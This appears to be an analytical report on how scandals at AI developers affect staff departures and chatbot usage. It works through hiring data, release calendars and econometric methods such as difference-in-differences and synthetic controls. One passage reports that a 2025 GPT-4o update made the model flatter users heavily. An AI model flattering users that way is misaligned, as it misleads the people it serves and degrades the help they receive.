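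DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell sharply without any single scandal, from about twelve to one in the spring of 2023 to two to one by the summer of 2026. Of those who left in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Staff told Nolan about low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to list. DeepMind had also tightened its rules on publishing research, and a former engineer said people who had joined a research lab were suddenly asked to build products. If staff left because they felt DeepMind had gone back on an understanding with them, losing them is a reputational cost, even though most outsiders would not call the change a scandal.

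Hiring data can show a loss of interest among people who never apply. According to Gergely, Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 51% of coaching requests at interviewing.io, which prepares people for job interviews. OpenAI's share was 16%, which leaves 35% for Anthropic. Gergely suggests that Anthropic's "seemingly principled stance" may have improved its image. However, interviewing.io only began coaching for these labs in 2026, so there are no earlier shares to compare. SignalFire's website lists Anthropic's offer acceptance rate as 95%. That rate could stay high even as the company's reputation worsens, because candidates who distrust it drop out before they receive an offer.

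### What misconduct does to other employers

The most relevant study outside AI is *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019). It used Glassdoor data on eleven well-known scandals, including Uber's sexual harassment scandal and Facebook's misuse of personal data, and excluded accounting frauds and product recalls to concentrate on reputation. For five of the companies, it could measure week by week how often people who had clicked on a job advertisement from a similar company (such as Lyft for Uber) also clicked on one from the company with the scandal.

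| | Month before the scandal | 4–7 weeks after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked on an advertisement | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Started an application | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Clicked, people with advanced degrees | 4.8% | 3.5% |

Clicks returned to normal after about 16 weeks. The larger fall among people with advanced degrees matters for AI labs, which hire many of them. But the study gave each company equal weight, so two-fifths of the estimate comes from only 292 clicks, 119 on advertisements from United Airlines and 173 on those from Equifax.

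The same study found that average pay rose by 1.4% to 2.7% after a scandal, and by about 12% for people with postgraduate degrees. These increases, listed as the pay premium in the table of measures, lasted longer than the drop in clicks. However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* reports that average salaries did not change in the long run after financial misconduct, although employees' ratings of their companies kept falling. The results may differ because financial misconduct often leaves a company with less money for raises, whereas the scandals selected for the first study did little damage to the underlying business.

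Employees may also fear for their own careers. Radical Compliance's *The Salary Penalty for Misconduct* (2018) describes a Harvard study in which people who had worked for a discredited company were paid at least 4.6% less by their next employer, even if they had nothing to do with the misconduct. This penalty gives staff a reason to leave before a scandal breaks, but afterwards the lower outside offers could discourage them from leaving. There is little sign of such a stigma in AI, where rivals compete hard for OpenAI's staff.

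The best evidence on departures comes from DesJardine and Briscoe, who compared regulatory penalties at 735 large US companies between 2013 and 2020 with LinkedIn records of who left. Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* reports that violations with penalties worth 5% of annual revenue raised turnover by 3.93%. This appears to be a relative increase, so a company that normally loses 18% of its staff a year would lose 18.7%. According to FingerLakes1 (2026), the increase exceeded 10% when the violation was of a new kind or spread across more states. Leavers tended to join companies in the same industry with no recent violations, which is good evidence that they cared about reputation and didn't just want another job.

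An effect of that size would be too small to detect at a single AI lab. A lab with 4,500 staff and OpenAI's implied departure rate of 18% loses 810 people a year. A 3.93% increase would add 32 departures, but chance alone could change the total by up to about 79 from one year to the next. The minimum detectable effect is therefore nearly 10%, and it doubles if the analyst compares quarters instead of years.

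Mass departures after a scandal do not always reflect a loss of trust. Stanford GSB describes a study by Choi and Gipper that followed 362,000 people at about 150 companies involved in fraud between 1989 and 2008. Over the next decade they earned about half as much as similar workers elsewhere. Fraudulent companies tend to hire too many people while the fraud lasts and lay them off when it ends, and a LinkedIn profile rarely shows whether someone was laid off or resigned.

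### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

On 20 November 2023, three days after Sam Altman's removal, OpenAI's staff published a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. More than 700 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had taken part in the removal. They warned that they might accept jobs offered by Microsoft if the board did not meet their demands.

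The letter is strong evidence that a frontier lab could lose most of its value within days if its staff left. But hardly anyone left once Altman was back, so departure and retention rates would show almost no sign of this risk. The letter showed what would have happened under the old board, which ordinary staff data could not have done.

It also doesn't measure how sincerely each person meant the threat. As more colleagues signed, signing became safer and refusing more awkward. Staff also had a large share sale to protect, and Microsoft's promise removed most of the risk of unemployment. Some of the 700 would probably have stayed or gone to other labs. But even if only a third had left, OpenAI would have lost more than 230 people at once.

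Staff lost trust in the board. The directors had in effect accused Altman of misconduct, and staff responded by threatening the directors, although a theory that employees punish breaches of trust would have predicted that they would turn on Altman. Staff may have disbelieved the accusation, since the board gave few details, or cared more about the company's survival and their shares. The episode gives a board good reason to fear its staff if it removes a popular chief executive over safety, which weakens one of the ways a developer might enforce its own commitments.

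### Resignations around the Pentagon deal

Goldman (2026) reports in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI announced the deal hours after an all-staff meeting. Kalinowski resigned eight days later, on 7 March. She had led hardware and robotics operations teams since November 2024, according to Oreskovic (2026). She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". Her departure counts as a loss of trust because she gave the deal as her reason.

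Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research, left for Anthropic in the same week, but his reasons are less clear. exchange4media's *OpenAI's VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026) quotes a statement in which he said he wanted to return to hands-on research, praised colleagues who had already moved, and looked forward to supporting friends at Anthropic "at this important time". The last phrase could refer to the dispute with the Pentagon, but people also write such things about ordinary job changes.

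Two senior departures in ten days attracted a lot of press coverage, but a lab with 4,500 staff and an 18% annual departure rate loses about 16 people in an ordinary week. Researchers were also leaving before the deal. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported in January that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research lead. In mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described public resignations by safety researchers at both companies. To attribute later departures to the deal, an analyst would need to show that they exceeded the trend before it. OpenAI's hires-per-leaver figure covers 2025, so it can't show whether they did.

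Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on making models more capable, joined Anthropic from OpenAI in May and publicly resigned in September, partly out of fear of the models the company would train next, 不懂经 reports. Coxon also criticised Anthropic's safety practices in public, and Curi notes that several colleagues endorsed the criticism while staying in their jobs. A flow ratio counts Coxon's arrival in Anthropic's favour but doesn't count the resignation against the company unless Coxon joins another lab in the dataset. A company could therefore lose its most worried staff to universities and campaign groups and still have an excellent flow ratio.

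### Other reasons to leave or stay

Share vesting is the most important rival explanation for departures after a scandal. AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees earn them gradually, often over four years with none until the end of the first. Departures therefore cluster just after vesting dates. If a scandal breaks in the month when many recruits complete their first year, an analyst could easily mistake their departures for a protest.

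A rising share price encourages employees to stay. Anthropic's price per share rose more than tenfold between its funding rounds of March 2025 and May 2026. An employee who received shares worth $1 million at the earlier price, with three-quarters still unvested, would have given up about $7.9 million by leaving at the later price. Most people would stay for that much money even after a considerable loss of trust. Anthropic's high retention could therefore reflect its share price as much as its reputation, and high retention through a scandal would not show that staff were happy.

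Tender offers and listings make staff more likely to leave once they can sell their shares. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but many cannot sell the rest until May 2027. Some of them will probably leave that summer whatever happens to Anthropic's reputation. The same pattern is likely at OpenAI after its listing.

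Rivals also pay people to move, and in 2025 Meta made very large offers to researchers at other labs. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match them and said staff were staying anyway. If that is accurate, it is some of the best evidence of loyalty at any lab, because those who stayed turned down money that outsiders can roughly estimate. But they also held shares in a fast-growing company, so they gave up less than Meta's offers suggest.

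Newer recruits may be less likely to quit over a broken safety commitment. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Amodei has worried about people joining for the money rather than the mission. If such people make up more of the staff each year, the same breach would cause fewer departures in 2027 than in 2023, even if staff disapproved of it just as much.

Researchers also leave to start companies. David Silver, who led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and founded Ineffable Intelligence, which Nolan says is valued at $5.1 billion. Because investors are eager to fund such start-ups, researchers have a reason to leave even an employer they trust. Founders also leave start-ups. Axios reports that Thinking Machines Lab has lost four co-founders in a year.

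DesJardine and Briscoe's comparison of destinations suggests a way to separate these motives. If a scandal at OpenAI drives people out, a larger proportion of leavers should go to labs they consider more responsible, and a smaller proportion to Meta or their own start-ups. In 2026 this test would have been weak, because Anthropic offered both a reputation for caution and some of the most valuable shares in the industry. Comparing leavers who gave up unvested shares with those who had already collected theirs would be more informative. Money explains the first group's decision less well, unless their new employer compensated them for the shares they gave up.

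### When a small team leaves

Total departures can hide heavy losses from a safety team because these teams are small. If ten people resign from a 30-person safety team at a lab with 4,500 staff, annual departures rise from 810 to 820, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. But the team has lost a third of its members, perhaps including the only people who know how to run a particular test. Something similar happened at DeepMind, although safety was not the issue. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting protein structures, have left, while the company as a whole still hires two people for each one it loses.

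Counting departures by team solves part of the problem. At an annual departure rate of 18%, a team of 30 loses one or two people in a typical quarter and almost never loses ten by chance. The chance of losing at least five in a quarter is about 1.2% for any one team, but a lab of 4,500 has 150 teams of that size, so about two of them will lose that many without any common cause. Journalists tend to write about those teams, so an analyst should choose which teams to watch before the scandal.

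Safety researchers can also harm the company in ways unrelated to the expense of replacing them. They know which tests the company skipped, and by resigning publicly they can show customers and regulators where to look. In the condition for keeping a promise, they raise both p, the chance that outsiders find out, and L, the reputational cost. Some continue this work after leaving. 不懂经 mentions former staff who founded AVERI, an independent auditing organisation. But once the people most likely to object have gone, fewer insiders remain who would notice or report the next breach, so a later scandal could produce fewer resignations even if the company's conduct had become worse.

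## Separating a scandal's effect from model releases

A capability release is the launch of a new model or feature that changes demand for a developer's products. Large developers launch one every few weeks, and each one affects the downloads, visits and spending that an analyst would check after a scandal.

Suppose a chatbot normally gains 3% more daily users each month. One month a scandal drives away 2%, but the company's new model brings in 4%. Users rise by 5%, and anyone who compares that with the usual 3% will conclude that the scandal did no harm. In another month there is no scandal, but a rival's new model draws away 2%. Users rise by only 1%, as they would have if a scandal had driven away 2% and no company had released a new model.

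### What releases do to the indicators

Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose late that month, according to Sensor Tower data reported by Muppidi in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reports that in December visits to Gemini's website rose by 28% while visits to ChatGPT's fell by 5.6%. Sam Altman declared an eight-week "code red" and told staff to concentrate on the core products. Students' holidays probably explain part of ChatGPT's fall, but if the press had caught OpenAI breaking a safety commitment that December, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the scandal.

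Launches affect some indicators much more than others. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026. Grok's US downloads rose by an estimated 16.6% that month, while its daily users rose by only 1.9%, according to the September issue of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief on chatbot apps. An analyst therefore can't use a launch's usual effect on downloads to correct figures for daily use. Some launch effects also fade fast. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, and Blacker (2026) reports in *GenAI Chatbots* that the Kimi app passed Grok in daily downloads for one day. Kimi's downloads were negligible again by the September brief.

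Companies choose their release dates, so the timing of a launch relative to a scandal isn't purely chance. A developer that expects bad press can bring a launch forward, and a rival can time one to attract users who are leaving over the scandal. Anthropic gave free users of Claude a memory feature on 2 March 2026, the Monday after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) describes this as an attempt to keep the consumers Anthropic had gained in the previous few days. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant the next day. There is no public evidence that OpenAI rushed the release, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) describes the model as a response to users' feedback on tone and relevance, so most of the work must have come before the deal.

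Other scandals arise from a release. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter its users so heavily that many called it unusable. OpenAI withdrew the update after a week, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). That August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, then brought it back after protests. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a large Reddit forum, examined 1,332 complaints about GPT-5 and found that at least 406 involved users' emotional engagement with the chatbot. Because GPT-5 arrived and GPT-4o was removed on the same day, even hourly data would show only the combined effect of the new model and the grievance. Comparing groups of users can partly separate the two. OpenAI restored GPT-4o first for paying users, who then had the new model without most of the grievance, while free users had the new model and could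 not switch back to GPT-4o.

### The calendar from January to April 2026

The dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, which led to the boycott and the jump in uninstalls, happened during a period unusually crowded with other events. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) and Anthropic's release notes for Claude (2026). Google's dates come from Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026). Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the start date of OpenAI's advertising test, and Pearl's *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (2026) mentions the Super Bowl commercial and the closure of Sora. The GPT-5.5 date comes from the Urdu edition of OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس* (2026).

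| Date | Company | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 and 16 January | Anthropic | Cowork, an agent for office work, opens to Max and then Pro subscribers |
| 5 February | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 8 February | Anthropic | Super Bowl commercial mocking advertisements in ChatGPT |
| February | OpenAI | First advertisements in ChatGPT |
| 13 February | OpenAI | Retirement of GPT-4o and other old models |
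| 17 February | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| 19 February | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 26 February | Google | Nano Banana 2, an image generator |
| 27 February | OpenAI | Pentagon deal |
| 2 March | Anthropic | Memory for free users |
| 3 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Instant |
| 5 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| 18 March | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 mini, including for free users |
| 20 March | OpenAI | $100 of credits for North American students |
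| 23 March | Anthropic | Claude can operate a subscriber's computer |
| Late March | OpenAI | Closure of the video app Sora |
| 9 April | OpenAI | New $100-a-month plan; a promotion on the $20 plan ends |
| 16 April | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 16 April | OpenAI | Advertisements reach Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| 21 April | OpenAI | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |

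The three companies launched six notable models in the 29 days from 5 February to 5 March. The only days around the Pentagon deal without a listed change are Saturday 28 February and Sunday 1 March, and Google had released its new image generator two days before that weekend.

Exact dates can rule out some explanations. Lee suggests that a new tool for importing memories from other chatbots may have contributed to Claude's jump in subscription revenue on 27 and 28 February. According to Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan*, the tool came out on 2 March, so it can't have attracted the subscribers who had already paid by 28 February, though it could have helped Claude keep them.

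The retirement of GPT-4o is harder to rule out as a cause. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the original. Suppose a user paid for a month of ChatGPT on 12 February and cancelled over the retirement on the 13th. The subscription would run until 12 March, so the customer would drop out of the figures about two weeks after the Pentagon deal and almost four weeks after the real cause. The first advertisements could also have driven people away over the same weeks.

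### Apptopia's monthly shares

Apptopia estimates each leading chatbot app's share of the group's US daily users. The August and February figures come from its March brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). The January figures come from the February brief, by Blacker (2026) in *Gen AI Chatbots*, the March figures from the April brief, and the April figures from the May brief.

| | August 2025 | January 2026 | February | March | April |
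| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT's share of daily users | 57% | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Change on the month (points) | – | – | −3.3 | −3.3 | −0.6 |

March was the first full month after the deal, and ChatGPT's share fell below 40% for the first time. But the fall of 3.3 points was the same as in February, when all but the last two days came before the deal. From August to February ChatGPT lost 15 points in six months, an average of 2.5 a month. If that would have continued without the scandal, the excess fall in March was

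3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8 points

The estimate of the scandal's effect depends almost entirely on what share ChatGPT is assumed to have had without it. The April brief also says that ChatGPT had "almost 52%" in September, so its average loss from then until January was only about 1.7 points a month. An analyst could also assume a constant percentage decline. Going from 57% to 42% in six months means losing 5% of the remaining share each month, and at that rate ChatGPT would have had 39.9% in March.

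| Assumption about ChatGPT without the scandal | Excess fall in March (points) | Excess fall, February to April (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share stays at 42% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Falls by 1.7 points a month, as from September to January | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Falls by 5% of itself each month | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Falls by 2.5 points a month, as from August to February | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Falls by 3.3 points a month, as in February | 0.0 | −2.7 |

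A negative number means ChatGPT did better than expected. On three of the five assumptions, it had recovered all of the excess fall by April. The scandal's effect may have worn off, or GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 may have won people back. The shares are consistent with either explanation. The least credible assumption is that ChatGPT's share would have stayed at 42%, but people make it without noticing when they attribute all of March's fall to the boycott.

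Even the 0.8-point excess is imprecise, because Apptopia rounded the August and February figures to whole numbers. February's true share could have been anywhere from 41.5% to 42.5%, which puts March's fall between 2.8 and 3.8 points. Allowing for rounding in both figures, March's fall could have exceeded the average monthly fall from August to February by 0.1 to 1.5 points.

The same problem arises with Claude's gain. Its share rose from about 1.5% in January to nearly 4% in February and 10% in March. Another gain of 2.5 points, like February's, would have brought it to 6.5% in March, leaving 3.5 points for the scandal and everything else new that month. But February's share was more than two and a half times January's, and another increase at that rate would have taken Claude to about 10% without any scandal. In its March brief, Apptopia attributed the rise up to that point largely to better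 products and app-install campaigns, and less to consumer support over the Pentagon dispute. A month later its head of research called the March jump "a step function, not a trend line", but did not say what had caused it.

### Revisions and the size of the market

An analyst who takes figures from several briefs has to check that they belong to one series. Apptopia repeated its January figure of 45.3% unchanged in May, which is reassuring. However, *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), the brief published in January, put ChatGPT at approximately 35% of US daily users, apparently for December. If both figures were comparable, ChatGPT would have gained ten points in a month when, by Apptopia's own account, it was losing users. The firm probably changed its method or its list of apps between the two briefs, though neither mentions a change.

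The briefs also contain smaller discrepancies. The March brief puts Grok at 12% in August, and the April brief puts it at 8% in September, just before a long rise. The April brief lists March as the fourth monthly decline in a row for ChatGPT, but according to Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the July brief, June brought its first rise in eleven months, which would make March at least the seventh decline. The July brief also added Meta AI to the list of apps, which lowers every other app's share. These differences don't prove that the 57%, 42% and 38.7% figures are inconsistent with each other, but a change of method could easily produce a difference of 0.8 points. Only a fresh download of the whole series would settle whether it did.

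The absolute numbers are more doubtful. Apptopia estimates that Microsoft's Copilot app had 1.1 million daily US users in March and about 10% of the market. That implies 11 million daily users for all the apps and about 4.3 million for ChatGPT. Similarweb estimated that there were 64 million American app users in May, so only about one in fifteen of them would open ChatGPT on a given day, which is hard to believe.

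An app's market share also depends on how many people use other apps. The market Apptopia tracks grew by 5% from February to March, so ChatGPT's share would have dropped from 42% to 40% even if it had kept all its users. About 2 points of the 3.3-point drop therefore came from growth elsewhere, and only 1.3 from people using ChatGPT less. ChatGPT's daily users fell by about 3%. In June, its share rose even though its US daily users fell by 1.7%, because other apps lost a larger percentage of theirs.

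*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimates that between January 2025 and July 2026 the leading US laboratories' closed models, which customers can't download, fell from 64% to 23% of all tokens on the routing service OpenRouter. Over the same period their use grew nearly fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion. Because share can fall while use grows, an analyst should count users or tokens where possible and use shares only when nothing else is available.

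### Short windows and controls for release dates

The simplest way to separate the two effects is to measure only the days between the scandal and the next launch. This works only if nothing else happened on those days and customers reacted at once. For the Pentagon deal, the window would be one weekend, and the United States also attacked Iran that weekend. The window would be too short to include customers who waited for their subscriptions to run out, let alone companies that had to put a new supplier through a procurement review.

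A longer window catches slower reactions but also lets in other events. For example, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared other Reddit communities with those whose questions ChatGPT could answer. In the summer of 2023, after the study's main window had closed, the gap between the two groups jumped to around 40% because many communities had restricted posting in a protest about Reddit's prices. A window a few months longer would have mixed the protest's effect into the estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

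An analyst who needs a long window can try to estimate what launches usually do and subtract it. In simplified form,

indicator = usual trend + b × launch + d × scandal + noise

where "launch" and "scandal" equal 1 in weeks when one occurs and 0 otherwise. The analyst estimates b from earlier launches, and d is then the effect of the scandal. Suppose past launches raised a developer's daily users by 2% on average, and users rose by 1% above trend in a week with both a launch and a scandal. The estimated effect of the scandal is 1% − 2%, or −1%. But if individual launches added anything from nothing to 6%, the true effect could be anywhere from a gain of 1% to a loss of 5%.

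It is wrong to treat all launches alike, since GPT-5.4 mini was a much smaller event than Gemini 3. Sorting them into types helps a little. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) separated OpenAI's new models from its price cuts when it studied how AI affects the ratings customers give to businesses. It found effects after new models, but none after the two events that combined a new model with a price cut. It is hard to see why a lower price would cancel the effect of a launch, and two events are probably too few to show whether it did. An analyst of scandals will often have no more than two events of any one type.

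The estimate of a scandal's cost should include the effects of some launches. Anthropic's free memory feature was partly a response to the arrival of people who had left ChatGPT. If it persuaded them to stay with Claude, OpenAI still lost them because of the deal, and subtracting the feature's effect would leave that loss out of the estimate. The analyst has to judge which launches would have happened without the scandal, which is hard because developers rarely publish their plans.

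### Difference-in-differences and the problem of rivals

Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected company with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. With A for the company that had the scandal and C for the comparison, which statisticians call the control,

effect = (A after − A before) − (C after − C before)

If A's daily users fall by 4% while C's rise by 2%, the estimated effect is −6 percentage points. Anything that changes both companies' daily users by the same percentage, such as a school holiday or a new fashion for AI, cancels out. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A's users would have changed by the same percentage as C's without the scandal. It also assumes that the scandal didn't affect C.

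A direct rival fails the second condition. Suppose A has 40% of the market and B has 10%, and a scandal moves 2 points from A to B. A falls to 38% and B rises to 12%. The calculation gives

(38 − 40) − (12 − 10) = −4

which is twice the true loss. In general, if A loses L and a fraction c of it goes to the control, the estimate is L × (1 + c). *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) proves the general result, that the method subtracts whatever the event did to the control group. If the scandal instead makes people distrust all chatbots and B loses 1 point, the estimate is −1 and understates the loss. Spillovers distort stock-market benchmarks in the same way.

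When the direction of the error is known, the estimate can serve as a limit. If B lost nothing and gained no more than A lost, then c is between 0 and 1, and an estimate of −4 means that A's true loss was 2 to 4 points. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) sets out the conditions for such limits and cites several recent studies that rely on them.

In Apptopia's share figures, the result for ChatGPT depends heavily on the choice of control. The last column repeats the calculation for January to February, nearly all of which came before the deal.

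| Control | Control's change in March (points) | Estimated effect in March | Same calculation for February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | about +6 | −9.3 | −5.8 |
| Gemini | about 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Copilot | about 0 | −3.3 | −3.3 |
| Grok | −1.8 | −1.5 | −3.4 |

The estimates for March range from −1.5 to −9.3 points. With Gemini or Copilot as the control, an equally large "effect" appears in February, a month too early. This pre-trend, a movement in the indicator that began before the event, violates the assumption of parallel trends. Subtracting February's estimate from March's leaves no effect with Gemini or Copilot, a loss of 3.5 points with Claude and a gain of 1.9 points with Grok.

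Claude is the worst control because it gained directly from the dispute. For every 100 users in the whole market in February, ChatGPT went from 42 to about 40.6 in March, while Claude went from 4 to about 10.5. Even if all the users ChatGPT lost had moved to Claude, they would make up only about a fifth of Claude's new users.

Gemini would be a bad control, even though Google had no part in the dispute. Its US downloads also rose by 9% that weekend, according to Lee, compared with an average daily increase of 2% over the previous month. Some people leaving ChatGPT may have tried Gemini. Others probably came for Nano Banana 2, released on the Thursday, or because of Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026), a promotional post from the Friday that also advertised a music generator. Both groups would distort the comparison. Using shares would distort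 it further, because shares add up to 100% and whatever ChatGPT loses has to appear at other apps.

Using only controls that the scandal could not have affected involves a tradeoff, which *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) describes. Excluding too few candidates leaves contaminated ones in the comparison, while excluding too many discards good ones and makes the estimate noisier. The problem is acute for chatbots because any app that follows the same trends as ChatGPT is also one that its former users could switch to. A music or language-learning app would be almost free of contamination, but its users don't come and go with new AI models.

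### Synthetic control

When no single company resembles the affected one, an analyst can build a comparison from several. The synthetic control method gives each control j a weight w(j). The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The analyst chooses them to make the weighted average follow the affected company as closely as possible before the event, by minimising

sum over earlier periods of [A − Σ w(j) × C(j)]²

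and then measures the gap between A and this weighted average afterwards. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) traces the method to a study by Abadie and Gardeazabal of what terrorism did to the economy of the Basque Country. The key assumption is that a combination which matched A before the event would have gone on matching it.

ChatGPT is a poor candidate for a synthetic control because it had 42% of daily users in February and the next largest app had 25%, so no weighted average of the others could match its share. The analyst could instead set every app's share to 100 in August and match the changes, which would put ChatGPT's index at 74 in February. But Gemini, Grok and Claude were all growing, so the analyst would have to give heavy weight to shrinking apps such as Perplexity and DeepSeek, which were losing users for reasons specific to those apps. Perplexity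 recovered slightly in March. A synthetic ChatGPT made largely from Perplexity would have recovered too, and the real one would have looked damaged by comparison.

Contaminated controls can bias a synthetic control estimate more than a simple comparison. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that the method may put most of the weight on the controls that the event affected. Suppose one of ten controls gained 2 points from the scandal. A plain average of the ten would exaggerate A's loss by 0.2 points. If the synthetic control gave the contaminated control 70% of the weight because it closely resembles A, the exaggeration would be 1.4 points.

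*The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) keeps the contaminated controls and corrects for them. Suppose synthetic A puts half its weight on B, and synthetic B puts 40% of its weight on A, with unaffected companies making up the rest. If a is the true effect on A and b the true effect on B, the measured gaps are

gap in A = a − 0.5 × b

gap in B = b − 0.4 × a

With measured gaps of −3 and +2.8, the only solution is a = −2 and b = +2, so A lost 2 points to B. The correction works only if the analyst knows which companies the scandal affected and has enough unaffected companies to make up the remaining weight.

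### Placebo tests

A placebo test repeats the calculation where there was no scandal, to see how large an "effect" ordinary movements can produce. The analyst can pretend that another company had the scandal. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* builds a synthetic version of each unaffected company and divides the typical gap between the real and synthetic versions after the event by the typical gap before it. If the company with the real scandal has the highest ratio, chance is a less likely explanation.

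A placebo test can never be convincing with few companies. If there are J unaffected companies, the affected one would rank first by chance once in J + 1 times. Apptopia's brief covered seven apps in March, so even if ChatGPT ranked first, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in seven, or 14%. Leaving out Claude and Gemini as contaminated raises it to 20%. To reach the usual 5%, an analyst would need at least 19 unaffected apps, and there aren't that many sizable chatbots. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* reviewed 31 studies that used synthetic controls and found that such small samples are very common.

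The analyst can also keep the same company and pretend the scandal happened on another date. Repeating the comparison with Gemini for February was such a test, and ChatGPT failed it. Dates on which rivals launched new models are useful to include because they show what a launch looks like in the same data without a scandal.

Placebo dates can show false effects when the timing of an event depends on things the analyst cannot see. *Large-Sample Properties of the Synthetic Control Method under Selection on Unobservables* (2023) simulated such cases, and the placebo dates showed false effects in at least 95% of the simulations, even though the estimator is sound in such settings according to the paper. An AI developer, for example, might cut corners on safety because it has just had a bad quarter. The months before the resulting scandal would then look abnormal for a reason connected with the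 scandal. A failed placebo test is therefore a reason to find out why the company acted when it did, but not necessarily a reason to discard the estimate.

### Comparing people who were more and less exposed

Comparing groups of one company's users avoids some of these problems, because everyone who uses ChatGPT gets its new models at roughly the same time. If a scandal is big news in the United States and barely reported in Brazil, American use should fall relative to Brazilian use. This assumes that use in the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend and that the news didn't reach Brazil.

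The published data allow only a crude comparison between the United States and the rest of the world. Lee reports that on Sunday 1 March ChatGPT's downloads fell by 5% in the United States and by 4% worldwide. If Americans make up about a fifth of downloads, as they do of visits, downloads elsewhere fell by about 3.75%, little more than one percentage point less than in the United States. Rounding could account for most of that difference. The comparison leaves out Saturday, when US downloads dropped by 13%, because Lee gives no worldwide figure for that day.

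An analyst can also subtract the same comparison for another app, a method called a triple difference, to adjust for differences between countries in the use of all chatbots. The estimate is still biased if users switch between the two apps. Suppose ChatGPT's use falls by 3% in the United States and stays level elsewhere, while Gemini's rises by 2% in the United States because some of the people who left ChatGPT went there. The triple difference is −3 − 2, or −5%, although the true effect is −3%. *Three's a crowd* (2026) offers a correction, but it requires some groups that the spillover didn't reach, and it fails if the spillover crosses both countries and apps.

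Tracking individual users would be better still. Apptopia's July brief looked at people who already used one chatbot and then downloaded another. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairings it examined, people spent more time in the app they already had. Repeating this analysis for people who downloaded Claude just after the Pentagon deal and for people who downloaded it after an ordinary model launch would come close to separating the scandal's effect from that of a release. Some of these people would have been using ChatGPT less even before they downloaded Claude, so the analyst would also need data on their earlier use.

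Apptopia's figures on overlapping users are less trustworthy. In its June brief, Apptopia says that Claude "is not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT", citing as evidence that 3.7% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude in May and 65.8% of Claude's users also used ChatGPT. These percentages describe the same group of people, so Claude must have had about 6% as many users as ChatGPT (3.7/65.8). But Apptopia also gives Claude roughly 17% of the market, and ChatGPT had 38% in April, which makes Claude more than 40% as large. Different definitions of a user might explain some of the gap. In any case, the overlap would not include people who gave up ChatGPT altogether.

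### When the test finds nothing

Many of these calculations will end in a null result, an estimate too close to zero to distinguish from chance. What a null result means depends on the minimum detectable effect. The study of Reddit communities, for example, estimated that posting rose by 5.1% after ChatGPT's launch, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%. The rise was not significant, but the result is still evidence against a large decline, because the interval excludes the declines of 8% to 25% that several other studies had reported for similar sites.

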